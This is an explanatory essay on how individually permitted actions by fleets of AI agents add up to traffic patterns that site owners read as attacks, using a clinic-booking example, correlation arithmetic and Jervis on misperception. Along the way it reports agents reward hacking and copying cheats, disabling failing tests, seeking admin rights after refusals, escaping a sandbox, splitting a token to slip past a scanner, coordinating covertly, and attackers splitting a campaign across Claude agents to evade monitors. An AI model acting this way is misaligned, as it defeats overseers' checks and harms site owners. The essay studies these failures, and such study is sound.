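# When individually benign AI actions add up to a pattern others read as hostile

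## What the problem is

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now work in large numbers on the same websites, code repositories and markets. Even when each agent follows the rules, their combined actions can form a pattern that the people affected interpret as an attack.

Suppose a thousand people in one city each ask a personal assistant, an AI program that can operate a web browser, to find an early doctor's appointment. All the assistants find the same clinic, which has nothing free, so they reload its booking page every five minutes in case somebody cancels. Each assistant loads the page twelve times an hour, roughly as often as a worried person with a phone might. Together they load it 12,000 times an hour, or 96,000 times in an eight-hour day, on a page that normally has a few hundred visitors. Hardly any of these visits end in a booking. The requests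 arrive in bursts from a handful of data centres, all with the same technical details. The page slows down but stays up. The clinic's web contractor looks at the log, decides that someone is trying to take the site offline, and starts blocking addresses.

Nobody was trying to do that. But the contractor was not being foolish either, given what was in the log.

### What each side sees

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, websites, code or accounts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and included only systems that met four conditions. Each had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones (in practice, make at least three tool calls by itself), be able to change things in its surroundings, and handle vague instructions across different kinds of task. The clinic's thousand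 visitors would qualify, but crawlers that copy web pages to train AI models or fill a search index would not. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents by their traffic, treats crawlers and browsing agents as separate categories. Many published counts of "AI bots" combine the two.

A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs, or that share one underlying model, whether or not they communicate. The assistants in the example serve a thousand users who don't know each other, but if one model runs them all, the assistants will tend to produce the same idea at the same time. Such fleets can be very large, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied depend on just three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

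A step-level check approves or refuses each action without regard to the others. It may be a filter for forbidden requests or a pop-up that asks the user to confirm. Four of the indexed products, all browser agents, stop for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Loading a booking page involves neither, so a check of this kind correctly allows it, and allows the next 95,999 loads for the same reason. Such a check can completely miss harm that comes from the order of the actions or their combined effect. *AgentHazard* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate computers, starts from the observation that harmful behaviour often depends on the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* extends the point to groups of agents, which may lack the safety properties of their members and may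 have dangerous capabilities that no member has.

The clinic is the observer, meaning whoever sees the result and must decide what it means. A regulator, a state or another agent could also be an observer. The clinic sees a footprint, which is everything that a set of agents does to one target or shared resource over a stated period. Here the footprint is 96,000 page loads in a day. The log does not show the thousand patients' requests, which would explain the page loads. If the clinic concludes that the footprint shows intent to harm, that conclusion is a hostile reading, whether or not it is correct.

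### Four ways to get the same footprint

The contractor could be looking at any of four things, and they call for different responses.

1. Harmless steps make a harmless total, and the observer misreads it. The clinic is an example for as long as its page keeps working.
2. Harmless steps make a harmful total that nobody intended. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that AI bots account for about 35% of page views but over 65% of resource-intensive requests, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), because they favour obscure pages that its regional caches do not hold.
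3. Most of the steps are harmless and some are not. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found tens of thousands of queries, apparently from agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks, and among them attempts to hack three public data providers.
4. Someone has a hostile plan and divides it into steps that each look harmless, which is deliberate splitting. The hacking group GTG-1002, as Anderson recounts, used Anthropic's Claude model to break a spying campaign into innocent-looking subtasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out.

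Whether a crowd of agents is only mistaken for an attack or actually overloads its target depends on the target as much as on the agents. In March 2020 the Australian government's online services portal, myGov, crashed as people who had just lost their jobs in the first coronavirus lockdown tried to claim benefits. The responsible minister wrongly blamed a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic from many machines. In the minister's later account, quoted by Information Age, 95,000 users at 9.40 in the morning had set off the attack alarms on a system that had room for 55,000 and had averaged 6,500 the week before. Within weeks the portal could take 300,000 users at once, according to iTnews' *Minister's myGov DDoS attack claim ruled out once and for all*, so the same crowd would by then have done no harm.

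Other writers divide the subject differently. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) divides unlawful acts by groups of agents into those that somebody designed the agents to commit and those that emerge unplanned from their interaction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents back to the people who run them, sorts harm by whether the operator was benign or malicious. Both classify harm, so neither covers a pattern of actions that looked bad but harmed nobody. If agents tried to hack a data provider during a routine research task, both would also tend to classify the case as unplanned or benign, and the data provider might disagree.

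### Why the observer often cannot tell

In May 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said that DDoS attacks had disabled its public comment system during a fight over internet regulation. Its inspector general later concluded that the likely causes were design faults in the system and the television host John Oliver, who had urged viewers to file comments. According to PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*, the FCC's staff believed it was under attack because they had found many automated hits that did not lead to a comment, and had traced them to cloud providers. The clinic's log also shows many automated hits from cloud providers that did not lead to a booking.

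The inspector general also listed identical requests, identical user-agents (the line of text with which a browser identifies itself) and large waves of simultaneous activity as possible signs of coordination. Investigators found no evidence of such coordination, which helped to clear the crowd. The same test would count against the clinic's thousand assistants, because copies of one product can send identical requests under identical names in simultaneous waves without any coordination. A rule of thumb that works on human crowds therefore wrongly suggests hostility when applied to a fleet of assistants.

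A site learns little from how its visitors identify themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported that 414,210 visits to one marketplace came from attackers who were trying out stolen passwords while posing as AI agents. A real agent identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser, which is not rare among legitimate products. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, six present themselves as something like Google's Chrome browser, seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site can verify, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

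Agents with harmless purposes also have a reason to hide that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured what websites serve to visitors that declare themselves as AI, and found that about one site in five refuses them. Most of those refusals disappear when the same agent claims to be a browser. So an operator who only wants to book a doctor's appointment gains by disguising the agent. The disguise makes the agent look more like an intruder, and sites tighten their defences further. This is a security dilemma in the sense used in international relations, where measures one party takes for its own safety make others feel threatened.

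Even when a site owner can identify a bot, they may not know why it is visiting. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work at Cloudflare, write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than a third of crawler activity on the company's network comes from bots that mix search, AI training and agent use, so a site owner cannot tell which of these a given visit serves.

Observers may also have to act before they know whether a pattern is hostile. The Australian minister withdrew the accusation in less than two hours, as iTnews' *Minister backflips on myGov DDoS attack claim* reported. The FCC's claim stood for fifteen months, until the inspector general's report [came out in August 2018]. Rebecca Skinner, the head of the agency behind myGov, later told a senate inquiry that the agency had to investigate whenever the alarms went off, and that it would bring in the national cyber security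 centre each time. That seems right, because waiting for certainty will sometimes give an attacker like GTG-1002 time to work through its list of subtasks.

### What "benign" means, and who decides

An individual step is benign if it is permitted, proportionate to the task, and not intended to cause harm. A series of benign steps can still add up to damage, such as an accidental overload.

Permission to visit a site would seem to be the owner's to give or refuse, but owners often have not said whether they allow agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that most of the refusals it recorded appear in no published policy, so a careful operator could not have looked them up. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should leave alone, but its designers meant it for crawlers, not for assistants running an errand for one person. Perplexity, the company behind the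 browser agent Comet, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and may ignore such restrictions. Amazon threatened legal action over the same visits that Perplexity was defending, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Proportion is harder for either side to judge. An assistant can defensibly reload a page every five minutes for one patient, but not every second. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists unlimited retry loops and instructions as broad as "resolve all complaints" among the faults of operators who mean no harm. But a rate that is reasonable for one assistant may be unreasonable for a thousand, and no single user can notice this. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components does not guarantee a good overall effect, which has to be assessed for the whole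 system against its purpose. A booking page is meant to get patients in front of doctors, so by that standard 96,000 page loads with no extra appointments is a poor result, even if each assistant behaved politely.

Intent can be judged by looking at the operator. This works for the runaway retry loop, but less well for the agents that Cable and colleagues describe, which were given a mundane task and turned to hacking after ordinary methods had failed. Whether a language model intends anything doesn't need to be settled here, since a break-in attempt is not benign if it lacks permission. The rest of the agents' traffic is questionable too, because they sent their queries through urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats, to get around limits on their own internet access. Whoever set those limits would probably say that even a harmless lookup is not benign if the agent had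 to evade a restriction to make it.

In practice, the operator judges in advance, when it knows the task but seldom the total number of requests. The observer judges while the requests are arriving. A regulator or a court may judge long afterwards, with records that neither the operator nor the observer had.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Crowds and crawlers were overloading websites long before AI assistants existed. AI mostly changes how much effort this takes, since a person reloading a booking page gets bored. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that AI can make existing actions so easy that they overwhelm systems designed for input at a human scale. The paper also notes a contrary view that AI is a normal technology whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. On that view, the clinic would cap the reload rate or open a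 waiting list, and the trouble would pass. That is probably true for one clinic, but the scale of the problem elsewhere is more worrying.

Weiss and colleagues announced that agent traffic on the open web had crossed a threshold in 2026, with more than half of all traffic now non-human. The claim that most traffic is non-human is better supported than the claim about agents. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how sites and agents might agree on terms of access, compares the available counts. Cloudflare classed 57.5% of page requests on its network as automated in June 2026. The security firm Imperva, counting all kinds of request, put the share at 51% in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. Neither company's figures separate agents from other automated traffic. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, does try to count agents, and it reported a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter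 of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

The numbers are firmer for shared code. On GitHub, the largest host of software projects, developers propose changes through pull requests. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own count that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Those agent-drafted requests numbered 110 million that month, roughly six times the March figure. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 had decided to plan for thirty times its existing scale. Several outages affected developers in the meantime. This was ordinary work, and most of it was presumably welcome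 to the people who had asked for it, but together it strained the service they all relied on.

Algorithms have traded and set prices in markets for decades, but general-purpose assistants that handle their users' money are newer, and the literature on agents relies on scenarios here. *A Criminology of Machines* describes a hypothetical network of AI financial assistants, legitimately deployed to manage portfolios, and lists their exploitation of loopholes among the harms that could emerge without anyone planning them. Darius and colleagues work through a case in which trading agents in an electricity market move as a herd and make prices unstable. A market regulator who saw either pattern would face the same question as the clinic, but with more money at stake and with agents that may never have exchanged a message.

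## How harmless steps build up into one footprint

Agents that have never exchanged a message can still leave a footprint that looks planned. This can happen when one agent repeats an action, many copies of an agent act at the same moment, agents imitate what they find others doing, or an agent that fails tries harder. These behaviors tend to occur together, because when a website stops working, every agent using it has a reason to retry at once.

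### One agent repeating itself

Each of the clinic's assistants loads the booking page 96 times in an eight-hour day. An assistant that reloaded every second would load it 28,800 times in the same period. This repetition requires only a task with no stopping point and a page that does not change. A check that looks at each step separately would miss it, because detecting repetition requires counting loads across the whole series.

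Language models are prone to this kind of loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model working on a puzzle with movable joints kept repeating sequences of three or more moves, and it often ran out of moves before solving the puzzle. The paper suggests that this happens because a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model's next input is almost the same as its last. An assistant that keeps checking a fully booked appointments page also gets almost the same input each time.

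Newer models vary their attempts, though not always usefully. *LEAF* (2026) tested agents that control robots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On two tasks where the failure was obvious, such as a card tipping off a shelf, the agents repeated the choice that had caused it in 25 of 28 retries and mostly changed details like the speed of approach. In a web log, a long run of slightly different failing requests could easily look like someone searching for a vulnerability.

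### Many copies at once

Copies of one model often do the same thing without any coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several cases from experiments with its Claude models. In one, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

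Anthropic's agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents, which could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which badly hurt their scores. Anthropic gives no figures for that game, so the branch names are stronger evidence. A project owner who saw 18 new accounts create the same oddly specific branch would reasonably suspect that one person was behind them all.

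A short formula shows how much this sameness matters. Suppose each of N agents produces an amount of traffic that varies with standard deviation σ, the typical distance from its average. The variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the N separate variances, Nσ², plus a contribution of ρσ² from each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Here ρ is the correlation between two agents. It is 0 if their ups and downs are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. Taking the square root gives:

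standard deviation of the total = σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If each agent's action has a standard deviation of σ and any two agents' actions have a correlation of ρ, the total for 1,000 agents has a standard deviation of about 32σ when ρ = 0 and about 318σ when ρ = 0.1. So a correlation that would be hard to notice between any two agents makes the total vary about ten times as much.

In the clinic's case, suppose each assistant has a one-in-five chance of loading the page in any given minute. Then σ is 0.4, and the average is 200 loads a minute whatever the correlation. If the assistants are independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 13 loads, and the contractor sees a smooth line. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 127. A minute with 450 loads is then only two standard deviations above average, whereas independent assistants would almost never produce one.

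The same ρ can also come from different behaviour. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case where all agents copy one common choice with a fixed probability and otherwise choose independently. If that probability were 0.1 at the clinic, most minutes would look ordinary, but in about ten minutes of an eight-hour day all 1,000 assistants would load the page together, and in nearly forty none would. The contractor would see sudden spikes in traffic and minutes with no requests at all, even though no attacker was involved.

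*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a closely related formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), to calculate how many independent agents a group is worth. At ρ = 0.1, the thousand assistants are worth about ten, and adding more never raises the figure above ten. A contractor who treats the visits as a thousand separate decisions to come to the site is therefore badly overcounting.

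*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes copies swinging back and forth in this way. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, each had one job to submit to either of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B two. The agents could see how many requests each server had received and refused in the previous round, but not each other's current choices. All 16 first chose A. The ten that A turned away all switched to B, and the eight that B turned away all went back to A. The same thing happened in all 12 groups. Each group made 36 requests to finish 16 jobs, compared with about 29 when the experimenters hid the request counts.

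These agents were not colluding. In later tests, Ezaki and colleagues could predict how many jobs a group would finish, usually to within a small fraction of a job, by assuming that each agent chose independently with the same probabilities. The agents had the same input and the same strong preference, which someone who saw only the servers' logs could not know.

A step-level check examines one action by one agent, so it cannot find this pattern, which is a correlation between agents. Creating a branch is fine on its own, and so is sending a job to the server that looks free.

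### Copying between agents

Agents can also become alike by seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this (design and analysis were fixed in advance), using six frontier models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test anyway, typically by returning the wrong answer. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates'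 code from the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty team record, first round | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
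| Network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

In a separate experiment, Vaid traced the high first-round figure to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when the sentence was absent.

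In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated reached 30% within a few rounds. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In the team experiments, an automated check labelled each submission. This step-level check made things worse because other agents treated its approval of one cheat as permission to do the same. When the record included an audit reversing the approval, copying of the same code fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied it, perhaps because the record also contained a method that worked.

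The study is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The cheat was also against the rules, so the experiments show how a bad step spreads among agents that would seldom take it alone. Permitted steps probably spread at least as easily, since no rule forbids them, but Vaid did not test that. If one assistant posted on a shared forum that the clinic releases cancelled slots at eight o'clock, a thousand assistants might well load the clinic's page at eight. A step-level check should allow both reading the tip and loading the page.

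In one well-known case outside controlled experiments, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used a hidden message board, and one of them justified carrying on with the words "peers doing it". Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence was, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

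### Retrying harder after each failure

Retrying a failed request is usually sensible, since many faults clear up by themselves, but it becomes a problem when several layers of software all retry. In September 2026, engineers at Uber calculated the effect in a chain of services where each calls the next. If the fourth service fails and every caller retries once, the second service receives twice its normal requests, the third four times and the fourth eight times. The extra load then speeds up the failure.

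The clinic's assistants could do the same. If the assistant, its browsing tool and a network relay each try twice, the clinic receives eight requests for each intended page load. Just as the page began to fail, the thousand assistants would go from 12,000 requests an hour to 96,000, as many as they normally make in a day. A check at any one layer would find only a single, ordinary retry.

Agents can also change what they try. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added obstacles, some of which only outside help could remove, to software repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. They marked the point at which an agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. Across eight models, agents facing an obstacle they couldn't remove reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls, and 34% continued until they had used all 80 steps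 allowed.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that it had no permission to change. By the fifth step, the system had refused the agent's edit and its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. Chen and colleagues detected unsafe requests like these in about 4% of runs, and every one came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. A legitimate task and a refusal thus lead to a string of ordinary retries that sometimes ends in an action no owner would permit. The agents that turned to hacking during ordinary data-retrieval tasks had followed the same course.

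Models differ widely in this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always stopped before the limit, after ten or eleven further calls, while Kimi K2.5 usually ran to the end. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18% of runs. Developers can therefore change this tendency, and a newer model will not necessarily have less of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that kept trying where earlier models had given up. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) so it could post a result publicly on GitHub, despite instructions to post only to Slack.

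The same model also got around a check on individual steps. A scanner had blocked it for using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The block showed the model what to avoid, so it split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. The whole token therefore never passed through the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must also assess the outcome a sequence of actions is working toward.

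Explanations of why a refusal should lead to worse behaviour, and not just more of the same, are still conjecture. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that models seldom meet refusals in training, so a refusal pushes them into situations where they make more mistakes, and each mistake takes them further from what they know. In the standard theory of imitation learning, the bound on total mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run can quadruple the mistakes. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis and reports finding no study that tests it.

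### How alike deployed agents are

Agents in a laboratory usually share a model and a prompt. Deployed assistants have different users, histories and tools, and they do not all run on the same model, so ρ should be lower for them. Anthropic says this about its own results, though it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Ezaki and colleagues tested part of the objection. In the last round of a similar task, nine agents remained, and the two servers together could finish eight jobs. When agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had identical information, they all chose the same server and finished six jobs. When each agent also received a different random number, with no instruction to use it, they finished 7.25 on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved from about 5 to 7.25. But varied contexts help only if the model responds to the part that varies, and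 Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers completely, while GPT-6 Luna ignored them almost completely.

Using different models does not make agents independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 language questions and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such figures depend on the baseline, since models may agree because some questions are hard for all of them. Kohli checked for this by shuffling errors among questions of similar difficulty, which left a correlation of only 0.06, so difficulty explains little of the 0.39. However, these studies all measure correlations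 between answers to shared questions, so a site owner cannot use them to work out how closely agents' visits will coincide.

The best field data come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts there, from about 185,000 active agents. The evidence on how alike the agents are is mixed. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), each agent's human owner writes files that set its beliefs and posting rules, which favours variety. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology, but that these descriptions hardly predicted what the agents did. None of these studies gives a value of ρ that would fit the formula.

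The objection is right about the direction, but in a large fleet even a small ρ matters. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.003 doubles the standard deviation of the total. With a million, a correlation of 0.001 multiplies it by more than thirty. Splitting the thousand assistants evenly among three unrelated models, with ρ = 0.1 within each, would only reduce it from 318σ to about 185σ.

Using a variety of models can even do harm. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a resource with limited capacity, and mixing models increased overload when the resource was scarce. The models were small and old, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

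*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) calculates a group's effective diversity from the correlations between its members' sequences of actions. A website could measure ρ by running the same calculation on its logs, but it would first have to tell one agent's requests from another's, and most agent products do not publish the identifiers this requires.

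## How an observer infers hostility from a pattern

A site owner who finds 96,000 page loads in a log has to infer what the visitors wanted from what they did. Bayes' rule describes how to make this inference, but someone who applies it carelessly can turn many trivial clues into a confident but false conclusion that an attack is under way.

### Adding up weak clues

The observer begins with prior odds, meaning the odds of hostility before anyone looks at this particular log. Each clue then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the actor is hostile than if it is not. A clue with a ratio of 1 is useless, and one with a ratio below 1 points towards innocence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies everything together:

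posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose that one footprint in 10,000 comes from an attacker, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The log contains 200 steps, and an attacker is 1.05 times as likely as an ordinary visitor to take each one. A single step raises the probability of an attack from 0.0100% to 0.0105%, and nobody would act on that. But all 200 steps together multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,300. The posterior odds are then 17,300 to 9,999, a probability of about 63%.

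That calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that for a given kind of visitor, hostile or not, seeing one step doesn't change the chance of seeing the next. If the 200 steps carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the combined ratio is about 7 and the probability of an attack is about 0.07%. Treating all 200 steps in the same log as independent gives a probability 900 times as high.

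An agent's steps on a single task depend on each other. Once an assistant has reloaded a full booking page ten times, an eleventh reload is almost certain, whether the assistant is working for a patient or an attacker. The eleventh reload therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, whatever the ratio for the first. Strictly, the observer should calculate each ratio given all the earlier steps, because treating the reloads as independent counts the same evidence repeatedly.

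Correlation also weakens the evidence from a fleet of agents. The formula for the number of independent agents a group is equivalent to, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), also gives a rough count of independent clues. (The count is exact if the measurements are normally distributed with the same correlation for hostile and harmless visitors.) If 200 agents contribute one step each, a correlation of 0.02 reduces the 200 clues to the equivalent of about 40. A correlation of 0.1 reduces them to fewer than ten, and the probability of an attack falls to 0.016%.

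An observer who correctly accounts for dependence between steps still needs to know how much more likely each step is to come from an attacker, and small errors in these ratios compound. With 200 independent steps, a ratio of 1.04 gives a 20% probability of attack and a ratio of 1.06 gives 92%, and no web contractor could tell which ratio is right. One distinctive clue is much safer to use because a similar error barely changes the result. A step that is 1,000 times more likely to come from an attacker counts for as much as 142 independent steps at 1.05, and on its own it raises the probability to 9.1%. If its true ratio were 1,050, the probability would be 9.5%.

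*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives an example of clues that look informative but are not. In the Second World War, Britain and Norway both detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this. The same course was also right for invading Norway, and the invasion took both countries by surprise. Each sighting on the shared part of the route was about equally likely under either plan, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. Jervis adds that the longer two possible routes coincide, the more information an observer needs to tell them apart.

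A patient's AI assistant and an attacker trying to overload a booking page take many of the same steps. With human visitors, an attempt to break in would distinguish the attacker. When an agent makes the attempt, it is weaker evidence that the person who launched the agent meant harm, because some agents try to get past a refusal while doing a legitimate task. The site owner is still entitled to stop the attempt, whatever the reason for it.

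### Plans that someone has split on purpose

Dependence between steps can also strengthen the case for hostility. Suppose one in 100 ordinary museum visitors asks when the guards change shift, and one in 100 asks which door is under repair. Thieves ask each question just as often, so each question alone has a ratio of 1. But ordinary visitors ask the questions independently, so only one in 10,000 asks both, while any thief who asks one also asks the other. A thief is therefore 100 times as likely as an ordinary visitor to ask both. If the thief instead sends two accomplices with one question each, a guard who hears only one of them learns nothing about whether that person is working with a thief.

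In the same way, an attacker can deliberately split a harmful plan into steps that each have a ratio close to 1, leaving evidence only in the combination. The hacking group GTG-1002 did this with Claude models in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anderson, Anthropic's monitoring systems failed once the group spread the harmful tasks across a system of agents. Anderson also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that track each agent's trajectory separately fail to detect plans split this way.

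Some models now come with classifiers that try to block every request in the most dangerous fields, but Anderson thinks attackers may still be able to exploit these models in other fields. Models with downloadable weights rely on their own refusals for protection, and Anderson considers them highly vulnerable.

The observer's suspicion is reasonable, because anyone who reviewed GTG-1002's subtasks one by one and passed them as routine work would have missed the single plan behind them. The observer has to ask whether a hostile plan explains the steps better than the ordinary explanation does. At the clinic it does not, because the thousand assistants all repeat one step, and either an attacker trying to overload the page or a thousand patients looking for a cancellation would produce that pattern. If each visitor had requested a different piece of the clinic's internal records, and the pieces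 had fitted together, the contractor would have had good reason to treat the thousand visits as one operation.

One famous campaign should make observers only somewhat more suspicious of other activity. Jervis argued that Hitler's career made statesmen much quicker to see an aggressor, although it did not change the probability that any given state faced one. GTG-1002 did show that attackers can split a campaign among commercial AI agents, which is evidence of what other attackers can now do. But it is very weak evidence of how many odd entries in an ordinary web log come from such attackers.

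### What people tend to see

People reading logs do not usually multiply ratios, and they make mistakes that no formula accounts for. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) used "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and bad guesses about how others will react. His 1968 article set out fourteen hypotheses about how such errors arise between states, drawn from diplomatic history and laboratory psychology, and several of them fit the clinic's contractor fairly well.

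One misperception is to see other people's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis explains this partly by familiarity. Officials know how much muddle and bargaining goes into their own government's decisions, but they see only the decisions another government reaches, so they look for a rational plan behind them. Jervis notes the same habit in labour disputes, where each side may wrongly believe that someone higher up controls the other, and in the US House of Representatives, where members of each party tend to think the other party is more united. A contractor who sees a thousand visits in step is likely to assume that they were coordinated.

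Observers who suspect that AI agents are coordinating are sometimes right. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. These agents were supposed to be working separately. An observer would still have been wrong to conclude that a person had planned the coordination.

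People also tend to believe that an action that harms or threatens them was meant to do so. Jervis developed these ideas in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to Snyder's summary in *Robert Jervis*, the book argues that mental shortcuts lead people to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause, and to underestimate how far those opponents are reacting to them. A slow page is therefore likely in itself to make the traffic look malicious to a site owner, although the owner cannot tell from an overload whether anyone intended it.

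First impressions are hard to change. Jervis cites an experiment by Bruner and Postman with playing cards whose suits and colours did not match. People found these cards harder to recognise than normal ones, and some mistook them for normal cards. Once a wrong guess was partly confirmed, it sometimes seemed that nothing could correct it. A burst of traffic from a data centre would provide that kind of partial confirmation to a contractor who has already thought of a denial-of-service attack.

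Training affects the first guess. In an experiment by Toch and Schulte, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, probably because training had made violence familiar and they had come to expect it. Jervis warns against concluding that the advanced students saw the pictures less accurately, and it is hard to say whether they would make better or worse decisions overall. A security engineer and a receptionist reading the same log may likewise start from different priors, and the engineer's may be better, because engineers have seen real attacks. An observer's institution matters too. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, proposes a "selective attention thesis", which says that observers' expectations and organisational interests affect which indicators they find credible.

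All this evidence concerns people judging other people or governments. Applying it to software takes a further step, because several parties could be responsible for what a program does on a visit: the user who asked for something, the company that runs the agent, the developer that trained the model, and the model itself, which may have chosen a method that none of the others wanted. The closest case in Jervis's article involves human agents in the late 1880s, when the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own representatives were obeying instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other.

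An AI company can easily believe that its agent did what the user asked while a website believes that the agent did what the company wanted. If the agent improvised, both are wrong. The company may also be slow to notice the misunderstanding. Jervis suggests that people who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can see them. Anyone who knows that an assistant is looking for a doctor's appointment will find it hard to imagine how a thousand such assistants look to a person reading a log that doesn't show their purpose.

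### Signals that are hard to fake

Observers would make fewer of these mistakes if harmless agents could prove that they were harmless. Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) introduced a distinction between signals and indices that helps explain why this is difficult. A signal is a statement of intentions that a liar can make as easily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that is too burdensome, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder points out that scholars now usually call these "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

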